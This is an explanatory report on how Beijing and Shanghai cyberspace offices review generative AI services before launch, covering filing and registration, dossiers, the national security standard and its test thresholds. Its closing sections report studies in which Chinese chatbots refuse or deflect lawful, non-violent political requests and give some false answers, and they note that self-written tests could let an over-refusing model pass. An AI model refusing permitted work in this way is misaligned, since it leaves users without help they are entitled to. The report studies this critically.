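# Generative AI filing in Beijing and Shanghai: how China's local cyberspace offices review AI services before launch

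## What must be filed, and who decides

A company in Beijing or Shanghai that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first take it to the city's cyberspace office, the municipal counterpart of the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The procedure depends on whose model answers the users. A company that runs its own model must test it, write a security assessment and apply to the local office for filing (备案), which the national CAC completes. A company whose product passes users' questions to a model that someone else has already filed needs only registration (登记), which the local office handles itself. Many services must also be entered in the national algorithm registry through an older, separate procedure called algorithm filing (算法备案).

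English-language reports often use "registration" for all of these, so it pays to check the Chinese word before comparing any two figures.

### The Interim Measures

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The heads of seven bodies signed the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023): the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency), the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The CAC led the work, which took only about three months from the public draft of 11 April 2023 to the final text of 13 July, according to Zou and Zhang (2025) in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*.

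The scope narrowed in those three months. Article 6 of the draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required every provider to submit a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI product to the public. The final text keeps both duties but moves them to Article 17 and limits them to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". This condition is the public-opinion test, and a service that does not meet it needs neither an assessment nor a filing under the Interim Measures.

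Under Article 2, the Interim Measures also do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Han Kun lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) explained in *平衡与发展* that this let developers build and train models with a much lighter compliance burden, and let ordinary firms use generative AI in their internal work with less worry.

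Where "the public" begins is less clear, because the text does not define it. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a client note from the same law firm, worked through the doubtful cases a week after the rules took effect:

- Selling only to businesses is no safe exemption. If the business customer puts the tool in front of unspecified members of the public, as with a customer-service bot, the supplier may well count as serving the public.
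- A closed test or limited beta may count too, once enough people are using it.
- A firm that wraps another company's model in its own product can be a provider in its own right.
- A service run from abroad is covered if it serves the public in China.

These are lawyers' interpretations from the first weeks. The CAC has never had to adopt them, but they are consistent with what lawyers reported a year later.

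### How wide the public-opinion test is

The Interim Measures also do not define the public-opinion test, and neither do the two earlier regulations that use it. Xie and Zhao instead use a 2018 regulation on security assessments, which the CAC issued with the police ministry. It lists two kinds of service. The first is any service that runs forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreams, information sharing or mini-programs, or that adds such functions to something else. The second is a catch-all for services that give the public a channel to express opinions or that can mobilise people for particular activities.

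A chatbot that talks to one user at a time does not clearly fit that list, but regulators seem to have resolved the question by reading the test broadly. In the two lawyers' experience, a service could meet it just by being open to unspecified users, or by letting them comment, leave messages or post. On that reading, nearly any chatbot that anyone can sign up for needs to file, and the July 2023 concession is narrower than its wording suggests. It helped laboratories and internal users a good deal but probably changed little for companies with consumer products.

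### Article 17 and the procedure that grew up beside it

Article 17 requires providers that meet the test to "carry out security assessments in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to complete algorithm filing under the rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks and selects what users see online. Both duties would have looked familiar in 2023 to anyone who knew those rules. The CAC had opened the algorithm registry in March 2022, and its *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), a regulation on "deep synthesis" (roughly, AI-generated or AI-altered media), had already extended the same duties to much of what people now call generative AI.

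Algorithm filing is fairly simple. The company fills in an online form with its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Article 24 of the recommendation rules sets the deadline at ten working days *after* the service starts, so it is hard to read the filing as a permit to launch. The April draft of the Interim Measures included the word "before" in the duty itself, but the final Article 17 omits it, so a literal reader might conclude that a company could put a chatbot online first and file later.

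The ChinaTalk newsletter article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reconstructed how filing works in practice from official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with lawyers who had taken companies through it between April and June 2024. The CAC had set up a second procedure for generative models alongside its older algorithm registry. Lawyers called the pair a "dual registration system" (双备案制), which this report calls dual filing. Algorithm filing remained largely a formality. The new filing was much harder, and officials or their contractors tested the model itself before launch.

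Very little published law describes this second procedure. Regulators did not use the lawyers' name for it, "generative AI (large language model) filing". The only public hint of it was that the results appeared in local offices' notices and on a separate page of the CAC's website instead of in the algorithm registry. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The interviewees also contradicted one another, for example about whether the company starts the process or waits for the CAC to ask. Their accounts are now more than two years old, so they are better evidence of how the system arose than of how an office behaves today.

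The phrase "relevant state provisions" adds a complication because China already had several security assessments. Xie and Zhao list one under the CAC from 2017, one from 2018 that companies in practice submit to the police, and a third under the industry ministry. In August 2023 they could not tell whether the authorities would merge them. By the time of the ChinaTalk interviews, the filing with the CAC had become the one that mattered for generative AI.

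Lawyers still describe a system of two filings. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The search and ranking algorithms need algorithm filing, and the generative model needs generative AI filing. But the guide also says that generative algorithms belong in the algorithm registry, and Bit Wise likewise found that companies typically put a generative model through algorithm filing first and then through the harder generative AI filing. A developer would therefore be unwise to take the example as permission to skip the registry for its model.

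### Two routes to launch

The second procedure has since split in two, according to who runs the model.

If a Shanghai company downloads an openly available model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own data and offers the result as a public chatbot, the chatbot needs filing, just as it would if the company had trained the model from scratch. If a Beijing company's travel app sends users' questions through an API (a software connection) to a model already filed by its developer and shows them the answers, the app needs registration.

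The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), limits registration to applications or functions that directly call the capability of a filed model, by API or in some other way. A fine-tuned model is no longer the one that the original developer filed, so the registration exception does not cover it.

| | Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Filing (备案) | Registration (登记) |
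|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A recommendation, ranking or content-generating algorithm | A public chatbot on the company's own or fine-tuned model | A public app that calls a filed model |
| Where it starts | The CAC's online registry | The local office | The local office |
| Who completes it | The CAC | The national CAC | The local office |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch, by the letter of the rules | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
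| What the company receives | A filing number | A filing number | A "launch number" (上线编号) |

Under the CAC's notice, services complete filing "at" the national CAC, while local offices carry out registration. Two other sources differ, but the notice is the better authority because it is both official and recent. The Fangda lawyers write that providers file with the provincial office. A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes one path for both filing and registration, from the provincial office up to the national CAC. The Guangzhou guide also exempts registration applicants from submitting a security assessment report. Whether Beijing and Shanghai do the same is a question for the section on the course of an application.

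Registration has even less published law behind it than filing. Article 17 does not mention it. *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), which announces the Beijing office's latest batch, cites only the Interim Measures and unnamed "relevant provisions". It also describes registered apps as "allowed to go online" (允许上线), which suggests that registration is more than record-keeping.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether China licenses generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, reported lawyers' observation that many firms now only had to register their assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan thought that regulators ran the system "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhang has a point formally, because Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires a licence only where another law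 or administrative regulation does, and the Measures never call filing a licence. But Sheehan's account seems to describe the practice better, since a company that cannot launch until an official accepts its papers is in much the same position as one waiting for a licence. Beijing's wording suggests that this is true of the lighter route as well.

### Penalties for launching without filing

The Interim Measures add few penalties of their own. Under Article 21, the authorities first apply the penalties in any existing statute that covers the breach, such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. If none does, they can issue a warning or a public criticism and order the company to correct the breach by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points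 out that the drafters removed a fine and the power to end a service permanently, both of which were in the April draft. A fine is still possible, but only under one of the other laws.

For a consumer product, suspension is the penalty that matters most. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, and that the risk is greatest for services with many users or illegal content. Evidence of what the authorities have actually done to unfiled services would have to come from enforcement records.

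### Whether the rules still stand

The drafters intended the Interim Measures to be temporary. Zou and Zhang explain that Chinese regulators use such measures to try out an approach before they commit to higher-level law. More than three years later, the Interim Measures appear to be still in force. Beijing's office cited them by their original title on 19 November 2026, and the CAC did so the next day. This evidence is indirect, but it would be odd for the regulator to base a new batch of filings on a text it had replaced.

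The higher-level law has been planned since June 2023, when an AI law entered the State Council's legislative plan. On 11 May 2026 the State Council published a new annual plan, which calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. But the National People's Congress Standing Committee's legislative plan, published the same day, lists AI only as a preparatory item, to research and draft now and to deliberate on when circumstances allow, as Legal Daily reported in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026).

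The NDRC, one of the seven bodies behind the Interim Measures, has promised to speed up AI legislation. Its spokesperson made the promise on 31 July 2026, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its high-technology department, repeated it on 3 November, referring to "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Neither gave a date. China had no national law specific to AI when Caixin reported Wang's remarks on 4 November in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

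Such a law could give the filing system more authority. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that algorithm filing and security assessment should move from departmental rules into higher-ranking law for that reason. Zhi listed this among the tasks for the next three to five years.

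## How an application passes through the Beijing and Shanghai offices

In both cities an application goes through two reviews. The local office checks the documents and the model, then sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews everything again and issues the filing number. Official texts describe this process only in outline. The most detailed account is *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, an unofficial practical guide from around the end of 2025 by Cui, Fan and colleagues, a legal team supported by a Beijing law society. It sets out separate steps for each city. Official notices and tenders confirm some of those steps. The rest are known only from practitioners, and an office can change its practice without publishing anything.

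### First contact

According to Cui and colleagues, the process can start when the office notifies a company that it has to file or when the company comes forward itself. This may explain why Bit Wise's interviewees disagreed about how the process starts.

In Beijing, an application starts with a phone call. The city's notice of 28 October 2026, which the news site Qianlong (千龙网) carried as *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), gives a phone number for filing advice and applications (010-55520144), which staff answer on working days from 9:30 to 11:30 and from 14:30 to 17:00. After the call, according to Cui and colleagues, the office emails the company an information form. The company returns it with a description of the model and joins a queue. Officials then decide whether the service needs filing. If it does, they invite the company to have its model tested on site, and they hand over the application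 form only after the model passes.

Shanghai's office announced on 30 April 2024 that it was accepting filings, about eight months after the Interim Measures took effect. Mok (2024) summarised the notice in English in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The notice covers services that meet the public-opinion test and are "to be offered", which suggests the office expected companies to apply before launch.

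According to Cui and colleagues, the Shanghai office gives out the application form at first contact. A company can send officials a description of its model and its technical plan to look at, but the office tests the model only once it has the full set of papers. The main practical difference for a developer is that in Beijing the model has to work and produce acceptable output before the paperwork properly begins, while in Shanghai a company can prepare the model and the paperwork together. The same guide describes a preliminary test in Guangdong similar to Beijing's.

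### The dossier

An application consists of a form and five attachments. Bit Wise listed the same five in 2024, so the core of the dossier seems to have been stable even while other things changed. Cui and colleagues describe the contents as follows:

- The application form covers the model's functions, intended users and uses, any filed model underneath it, the sources and size of its training data, and the computing resources behind the service.
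- The security assessment report covers the training data, the model's output and the company's safety measures. It ends with a conclusion on whether the service complies with the Interim Measures.
- The service agreement sets out the rights and duties of the company and its users, including how the company handles personal data and complaints.
- The data annotation rules explain to the people who label training data how to do it, with examples, and describe how the company trains those people and checks their work.
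- The blocked-keyword list contains the terms that the service intercepts. The guide recommends at least 10,000 and warns that some places expect more.
- The test questions include some that the model should refuse and some that it should answer, because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless.

Local offices may ask for additional documents. The guide mentions proof of the company's rights to its training data, letters appointing the people responsible for security and technology, and a certificate from China's cybersecurity grading scheme (等级保护). The guide's general chapter tells companies to submit bound paper copies under the company seal with identical electronic versions, but its Beijing instructions mention only electronic files such as PDF or Word, so it is worth asking the Beijing office which format it requires.

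Companies must also make sure that their documents agree with one another. Cui and colleagues warn that if the report misdescribes the data sources, officials may treat the discrepancy as a false statement. However, in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, a comparison of the Chinese and British systems, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

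Along with the papers, the company provides test accounts so that officials can use the product themselves. The Guangzhou guide calls for two kinds, one with the company's additional content filters switched on and one without. The unfiltered accounts show the model's own answers, which a good filter might hide. Cui and colleagues put the number for Guangdong at ten accounts of each kind. For Beijing and Shanghai they mention only working test accounts, so it is unclear whether officials there also see the unfiltered model.

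### Two rounds of review

The local office reviews the dossier's form and substance, and may ask for missing documents or object to the model's behaviour. The company then corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. In Beijing, if the objection concerns the test accounts or the model's performance, the company must rerun its tests before resubmitting. There can be several rounds. Bit Wise's interviewees described companies fine-tuning their models repeatedly until the regulator was satisfied.

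If the local office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC. Cui and colleagues write that experts there examine the documents and the model in more depth, the CAC asks the industry ministry, the police and others for their views, and the model goes through another technical test. Failing at this stage is more serious than failing at the local office. Both Cui and colleagues and the Guangzhou guide say the company must then file again, and neither mentions a way to appeal.

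A service that passes receives a filing number, and the authorities announce the filing. Bit Wise found in 2024 that local offices posted new filings on their WeChat accounts as they came, while the national CAC compiled them from time to time. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 requires launched products to show users the name of the model they run on and its filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Beijing's October notice adds a reminder to label AI-generated content.

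Bit Wise's interviewees reported that the CAC and companies stayed in contact after launch. Cui and colleagues advise companies to continue updating their keyword lists and test questions and to keep records of their internal assessments.

### Whether the local offices test models themselves

In 2024, Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another about, among other things, whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing. Bit Wise guessed that practice might differ between provinces.

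For Shanghai the best evidence is a procurement document, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项项目采购需求*, which lists what the city's office wants from a contractor. The work includes:

- at least 28 security assessments, for generative AI and for other services such as online news and new apps or functions that could mobilise the public
- at least two further technical assignments, which may come from higher authorities or from the office itself
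- at least six rounds of checks on services already online, including generative AI
- at least 12 person-months of on-site work, supporting the office as it answers phone queries about filing and helps applicants complete their papers.

The contractor must also supply tools for testing large models. It needs a project leader with a master's degree and a senior engineer's certificate, plus at least ten other people, at least two of them on site.

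The contract suggests that the office does more than forward papers. The document also supports what some lawyers told Bit Wise, that regulators outsource tests to third parties. But it does not give the contractor's name, the price or the date of issue. The contract period ends on 20 November 2026, and the work includes checks on AI-content labels under rules in force since September 2025, so the document probably dates from late 2025 or 2026.

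The 28 assessments are unlikely to cover every application. According to Cui and colleagues, Shanghai added 14 filed services in September and October 2025 alone. At that rate, a year's filings would far exceed 28, so the assessments would not cover them all even if every one were of a generative AI service. But 28 is a minimum, and the office may have its own testers or other contracts. The same contractor also helps applicants with their papers, which is a little awkward, though the document does not specify whether one person may do both jobs for the same company.

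Shanghai's Xuhui District has bought similar help separately. Its New Industrialisation Promotion Office invited bids in autumn 2025 under the title *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), with a ceiling of 1.25 million yuan. The contractor was to provide at least 40 coaching sessions on filing, 20 coaching sessions on registration and 15 security tests by the end of August 2026. The district wanted every service that should file to do so. The office handles industrial policy and is helping local companies through the process, so its tests don't show how the municipal regulator reviews an application.

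Beijing's process is less well documented. The clearest official hint comes from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Its *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) says the model for a Mercedes-Benz in-car assistant was "recommended for filing by Beijing" before it passed review by "multiple national authorities". That fits Cui and colleagues' account of the national stage, in which the CAC consults other ministries. "Recommended" also implies that someone in Beijing formed a view of the model, but they could have done so from the papers alone. The evidence for an on-site test therefore comes mainly from Cui and colleagues, who are well placed to know Beijing practice but do not speak for the office.

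Pi and colleagues also describe repeated consultation and testing with local offices, and note that this part of the process has no explicit legal basis. Both offices probably now test models before the CAC does, though the evidence is much stronger for Shanghai than for Beijing.

### How long filing takes in Beijing

Beijing officials told a press conference that the average filing time had fallen from four months to two, GMT8 Press (2026) reported on 28 February in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*. The officials attributed the drop to a "one-on-one" guidance scheme for applicants, which had helped 54 models complete filing and 43 products complete registration.

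The report does not define when the two months start and end. They could start with the first phone call, the on-site test or the submission of the full dossier, and end when Beijing forwards the papers or when the CAC issues a number. Counting from the submission of the dossier would leave out the queue and the first test, and stopping at the local office would leave out the national review. An average over completed filings would also leave out companies still revising their models.

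A company planning a launch needs to allow much more than two months in any case. Cui and colleagues estimate that the work before submission takes about five months: one to prepare the data, two to train the model, and two to adjust and test it internally. A company that already has a finished model could presumably save some of that time.

The claim of faster processing is at least consistent with national policy. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the full procedure to higher-risk models. In August that year, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies.

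### Registration

A company that only calls a filed model has less to prepare. It gets a registration form from the local office, assesses its own product and submits the required documents with test accounts and access to its API. Cui and colleagues say these documents include evidence of which filed model the product uses, a service agreement, a privacy policy, a keyword list, test questions and internal safety rules, which must contain a chapter on the standards for blocking illegal content. The local office then checks the documents and tests the product.

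According to Cui and colleagues and the Guangzhou guide, these applicants do not have to submit a security assessment report. Cui and colleagues describe registration in general, so this should hold in Beijing and Shanghai, although neither city's office has confirmed it in the notices and tenders described here. Registration still involves some security assessment, since the form has a section on it and Xuhui's contractor must coach registration applicants on the weak points in their security.

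Who makes the final decision is less clear. According to Cui and colleagues and the Guangzhou guide, the local office sends successful applications to the national CAC, but the CAC's notice doesn't include this step. Xuhui's tender fits the notice better because for filing it refers to the requirements of both the national and Shanghai regulators, but for registration it refers only to Shanghai's. The local office may simply report its registrations to the CAC, which would explain how the CAC can publish a national total.

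Registration now accounts for a large share of cases. In September and October 2026, local offices across China registered 224 applications or functions, while 133 services completed filing.

### Changes to an existing filing

Article 17 requires providers to file and to report later changes. Pi and colleagues give the deadline for reporting changes as ten working days, for both algorithm filings and large models. Cui and colleagues count failure to report a major change as a form of false filing, alongside forged documents, and warn that the authorities may treat it as a serious case. Their guide does not define "major" or give separate steps for reporting a change.

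A company that registers an app and then fine-tunes the model behind it needs a full filing. In Shanghai, a major change to a service with the power to mobilise the public can also lead to a new security assessment, according to the city's procurement document.

A change in the devices a service runs on may matter too. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in a headline on 9 November 2026 that Apple's AI service had added tablets and laptops and completed filing. It is unclear from the headline whether Apple amended its old filing or made a new one.

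Changes to filings rarely appear in the national figures. The CAC reported one for September and October 2026, by which time 1,245 services had been filed in total. Developers update their models far more often, so either most updates do not count as changes to a filing or many companies do not report them.

### Registration or licensing?

These steps are relevant to the disagreement between Angela Huyue Zhang, who considered the system registration, and Matt Sheehan, who considered it licensing in practice.

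There is some evidence for Zhang's view. Both cities pay people to help applicants with their forms, which a licensing authority would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep companies out. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to "fail", because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. The authorities publish only successes, so this claim can't be checked against a failure rate. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing, but regulators had not necessarily turned down the rest. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to launch them.

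Yet the lawyer's remark supports Sheehan at least as well. A regulator that never refuses an application can still keep a company waiting indefinitely, and the company would have no refusal to challenge. Bit Wise noted that some companies might be stuck in revisions for a long time. If Cui and colleagues are right about Beijing's procedure, a company whose model fails the first test never receives the application form, so no application is formally rejected.

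Shanghai's treatment of companies that skip the process also counts against the mild reading, because a duty merely to notify the regulator would not normally be enforced this way. In 2025 the city's office opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored generative AI functions without passing a security assessment, after the office had made them take the functions down. Cui and colleagues cite this as the office's first use of the Interim Measures to punish a provider.

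Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval", which is close to Sheehan's view, but they describe registration as mainly record-keeping without substantive prior approval. That description is hard to reconcile with the technical test that Cui and colleagues report. The test and Beijing's wording both suggest that registration probably involves approval too, with fewer papers and a local decision.

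The first-hand testimony in this debate still comes from Bit Wise's interviews of April to June 2024, since Pi and colleagues used public documents and registry data and did not interview applicants. The newer evidence is consistent with those interviews on the central point, so Sheehan's description is more accurate, at least for filing.

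## What the security assessment demands of a model

Companies carry out their security assessments against a set of basic security requirements, which has had two versions. The first, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), was a technical document, TC260-003, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have to pass the assessment themselves, were among the organisations that drafted it.

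The standard is not legally binding. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a 2024 explainer on the draft by Bit Wise, said it might become binding in practice. TC260-003 was linked more directly to filing, because it directed companies to assess themselves by its methods when they filed and to submit the report. The new standard's introduction says it supports both filing and registration.

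### The 31 risks

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Violations of "socialist core values" (8 risks) include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Discrimination (9 risks) covers ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, plus a residual category.
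- Commercial violations (5 risks) include infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
- Violations of other people's rights (7 risks) include endangering someone's health, defamation and breaches of privacy.
- Failures in sensitive services (2 risks) are grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medical information and psychological counselling.

The requirements are strictest for the first group of risks. A company's keyword list should contain at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks in that group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination in the second group. There is no minimum for the other risks. The bank of general test questions needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The questions that a model should refuse have to cover only the first two groups.

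### The numbers

Before a company collects training data, it samples each source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. It must not collect from a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that covers the 29 risks in the first four groups. After collection, the company samples the source again and applies the same limit. The rule excludes whole sources, so if 6% of a website's content is unacceptable, the company cannot use the rest either.

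The company then filters everything it has kept and tests the result. The main figures are as follows.

| What the company checks | Minimum size or sample | Limit or pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | A random sample before and after collection | At most 5% illegal and unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
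| Keyword list | 10,000 terms, updated weekly | None |
| General test questions | A bank of 2,000, with at least 1,000 drawn for each test | At least 90% of answers safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500, with at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500, with at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

Most of these figures were already in TC260-003. One change is that the new standard requires 4,000 hand-checked items from each medium rather than from the training data as a whole, so a company that trains on text, images and video now needs three samples.

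Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for safe answers appear in the main text of the new standard. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003, by contrast, required all the pass marks but only recommended the sizes of the keyword list and question banks. Local offices may not care much about the difference between requirements and recommendations, since practitioners warn that some places expect more than 10,000 keywords.

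The questions that a model should answer must cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A general chatbot therefore can't pass by avoiding politics. A company with a specialised model can leave out subjects unrelated to the model's field, but it must then put them in the bank of questions the model should refuse.

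### A worked example

Suppose a Shanghai company draws 1,000 questions from its general bank and has people judge the chatbot's answers. The chatbot passes if at least 90% of the answers are safe, so it can give at most 100 unsafe ones. The company must also have software, such as keyword matching or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and the chatbot must reach 90% there too.

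Suppose the company makes the chatbot refuse everything. A refusal contains none of the risks that apply to an ordinary chatbot, so the chatbot would presumably score 100% on the general questions. It would also refuse all 300 of the questions it should refuse, and the test requires only 285. Of the three output tests, it would fail only the one for over-refusal, which allows it to refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions it should answer.

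The 90% pass mark does not give political questions extra weight. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum of 400 on the first group of risks, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 200 of them. In theory, a chatbot could answer half of those unsafely and still pass if every other answer was safe. The separate refusal test makes this less likely, and a local office seems very unlikely to accept such a model.

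Two other features of the test matter more in practice. The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any other processing, so a company can't raise its score by filtering out bad answers afterwards. This fits the Guangzhou office's demand for test accounts with the extra filters switched off. The company also writes its own questions and, as Bit Wise points out, doesn't have to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. A model that would fail a test run by officials could therefore easily pass the company's.

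### What else changed in 2025

TC260-003 required a company that built on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to use one that had already completed filing. Lawyers disagreed about whether this ruled out foreign open models such as Llama, or whether enough fine-tuning would make them acceptable. The new standard does not include this requirement. A Beijing company that fine-tunes a foreign model still has to file the resulting service, but the standard no longer gives the local office an explicit reason to reject the underlying model.

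The new standard also drops some procedural detail. TC260-003 required services to suspend users after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, while the new standard lets each company set and announce its own threshold. TC260-003 also required three senior people to sign a self-assessment. It allowed a company to report that it fell short of a requirement if it explained why and, where it had already taken some measures, how it planned to comply. The new standard marks each item as compliant or non-compliant and has no rule for an overall result, so the regulator decides what happens when a company fails one item.

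The additions include regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and a section on models that run on the user's device. Those models need a local module that screens their output for keywords and keeps safety logs.

### How developers comply

Chinese industry analysts call the first technique "safe in, safe out". A model that never learns from forbidden material should be less likely to produce it. Companies find this expensive. According to Bit Wise, Alibaba asked in April 2024 for looser control of training data and more reliance on restricting output. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous Beijing tech worker who thinks companies may use non-compliant data and hide it. Regulators have still put pressure on data sources. According to the CAC's account of a 2025 clean-up campaign in Beijing, quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models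 originating from China*, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and set strict rules for its web crawling.

The second technique is fine-tuning. Workers label example answers as acceptable or not, and the company trains the model further on the results. The standard requires only spot checks of labels meant to make the model useful, but a second person must approve every label meant to make it safe. After an important update, the company has to assess the model again.

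The third is filtering while the service runs. The standard requires keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools to check what users type. Companies also filter what the model writes. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) observed this by intercepting the traffic between the browser and the server, which let them see text that the service sent but did not display. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five public chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 versions five times.

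All five services blocked some questions before the model answered, and blocked some answers while the model was writing them or after it had finished. Three also blocked questions after a web search but before the answer began. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. In one case Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping as China's leader, but the user saw only a content warning. The filters on questions behaved almost identically every time, while those on answers were erratic, presumably because the model's wording varied.

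The study counted only blocking by filters outside the model. A model can also decline or give the official line on its own, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean it answered the other 226 freely.

### What officials test beyond the standard

After a model passes the company's own tests, it must still pass the official ones. The best public clue to how the official tests differ comes from the technology company NetEase. According to Bit Wise, NetEase reported that provincial offices often wanted higher scores than the standard requires. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. This advice dates from 2024, is not specific to Beijing or Shanghai, and comes from a company that sells compliance services.

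The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that Pan and Xu also quote, reported that specialised CAC teams focused strongly on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions when auditing models. Neither account includes the officials' questions or marking scheme, so a company can know the published pass marks and still not know what it has to do to pass.

### What researchers find in the models

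Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to four Chinese and five American models, most of them 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just weaker or more cautious in general.

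The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which might explain its low figure. But its academic origins could also explain it, and ChatGLM is only one model. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled comparison on newer models. They asked for help with lawful, non-violent political activities and changed only the city names and the name of the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion, and the difference held even when the activity supported the government.

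These refusals go well beyond the wording of the standard, under which models should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit forbidden content, and answer everything else. A request about a lawful petition is neither. But the company writes the questions used to test the 5% limit on over-refusal and doesn't have to include any about petitions, so a model could refuse every request about petitions in China and still pass.

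Refusal counts also understate the effect, because models sometimes deflect instead, for example by pointing the user to official channels. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English.

### Is filing the cause?

None of these studies can isolate the effect of filing. Liu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of training data or company caution. The American models they tested also refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about the foreign democracy (none), so at least some of this sensitivity can arise without a Chinese regulator.

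Comparing downloadable models with hosted services helps show where censorship happens. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, after discarding any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. In about 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock patriotic answer instead of a refusal. The censorship persisted when users ran R1 on their own machines, out of reach of DeepSeek's filters, so some of it must be in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, so its size doesn't measure how often R1 censors.

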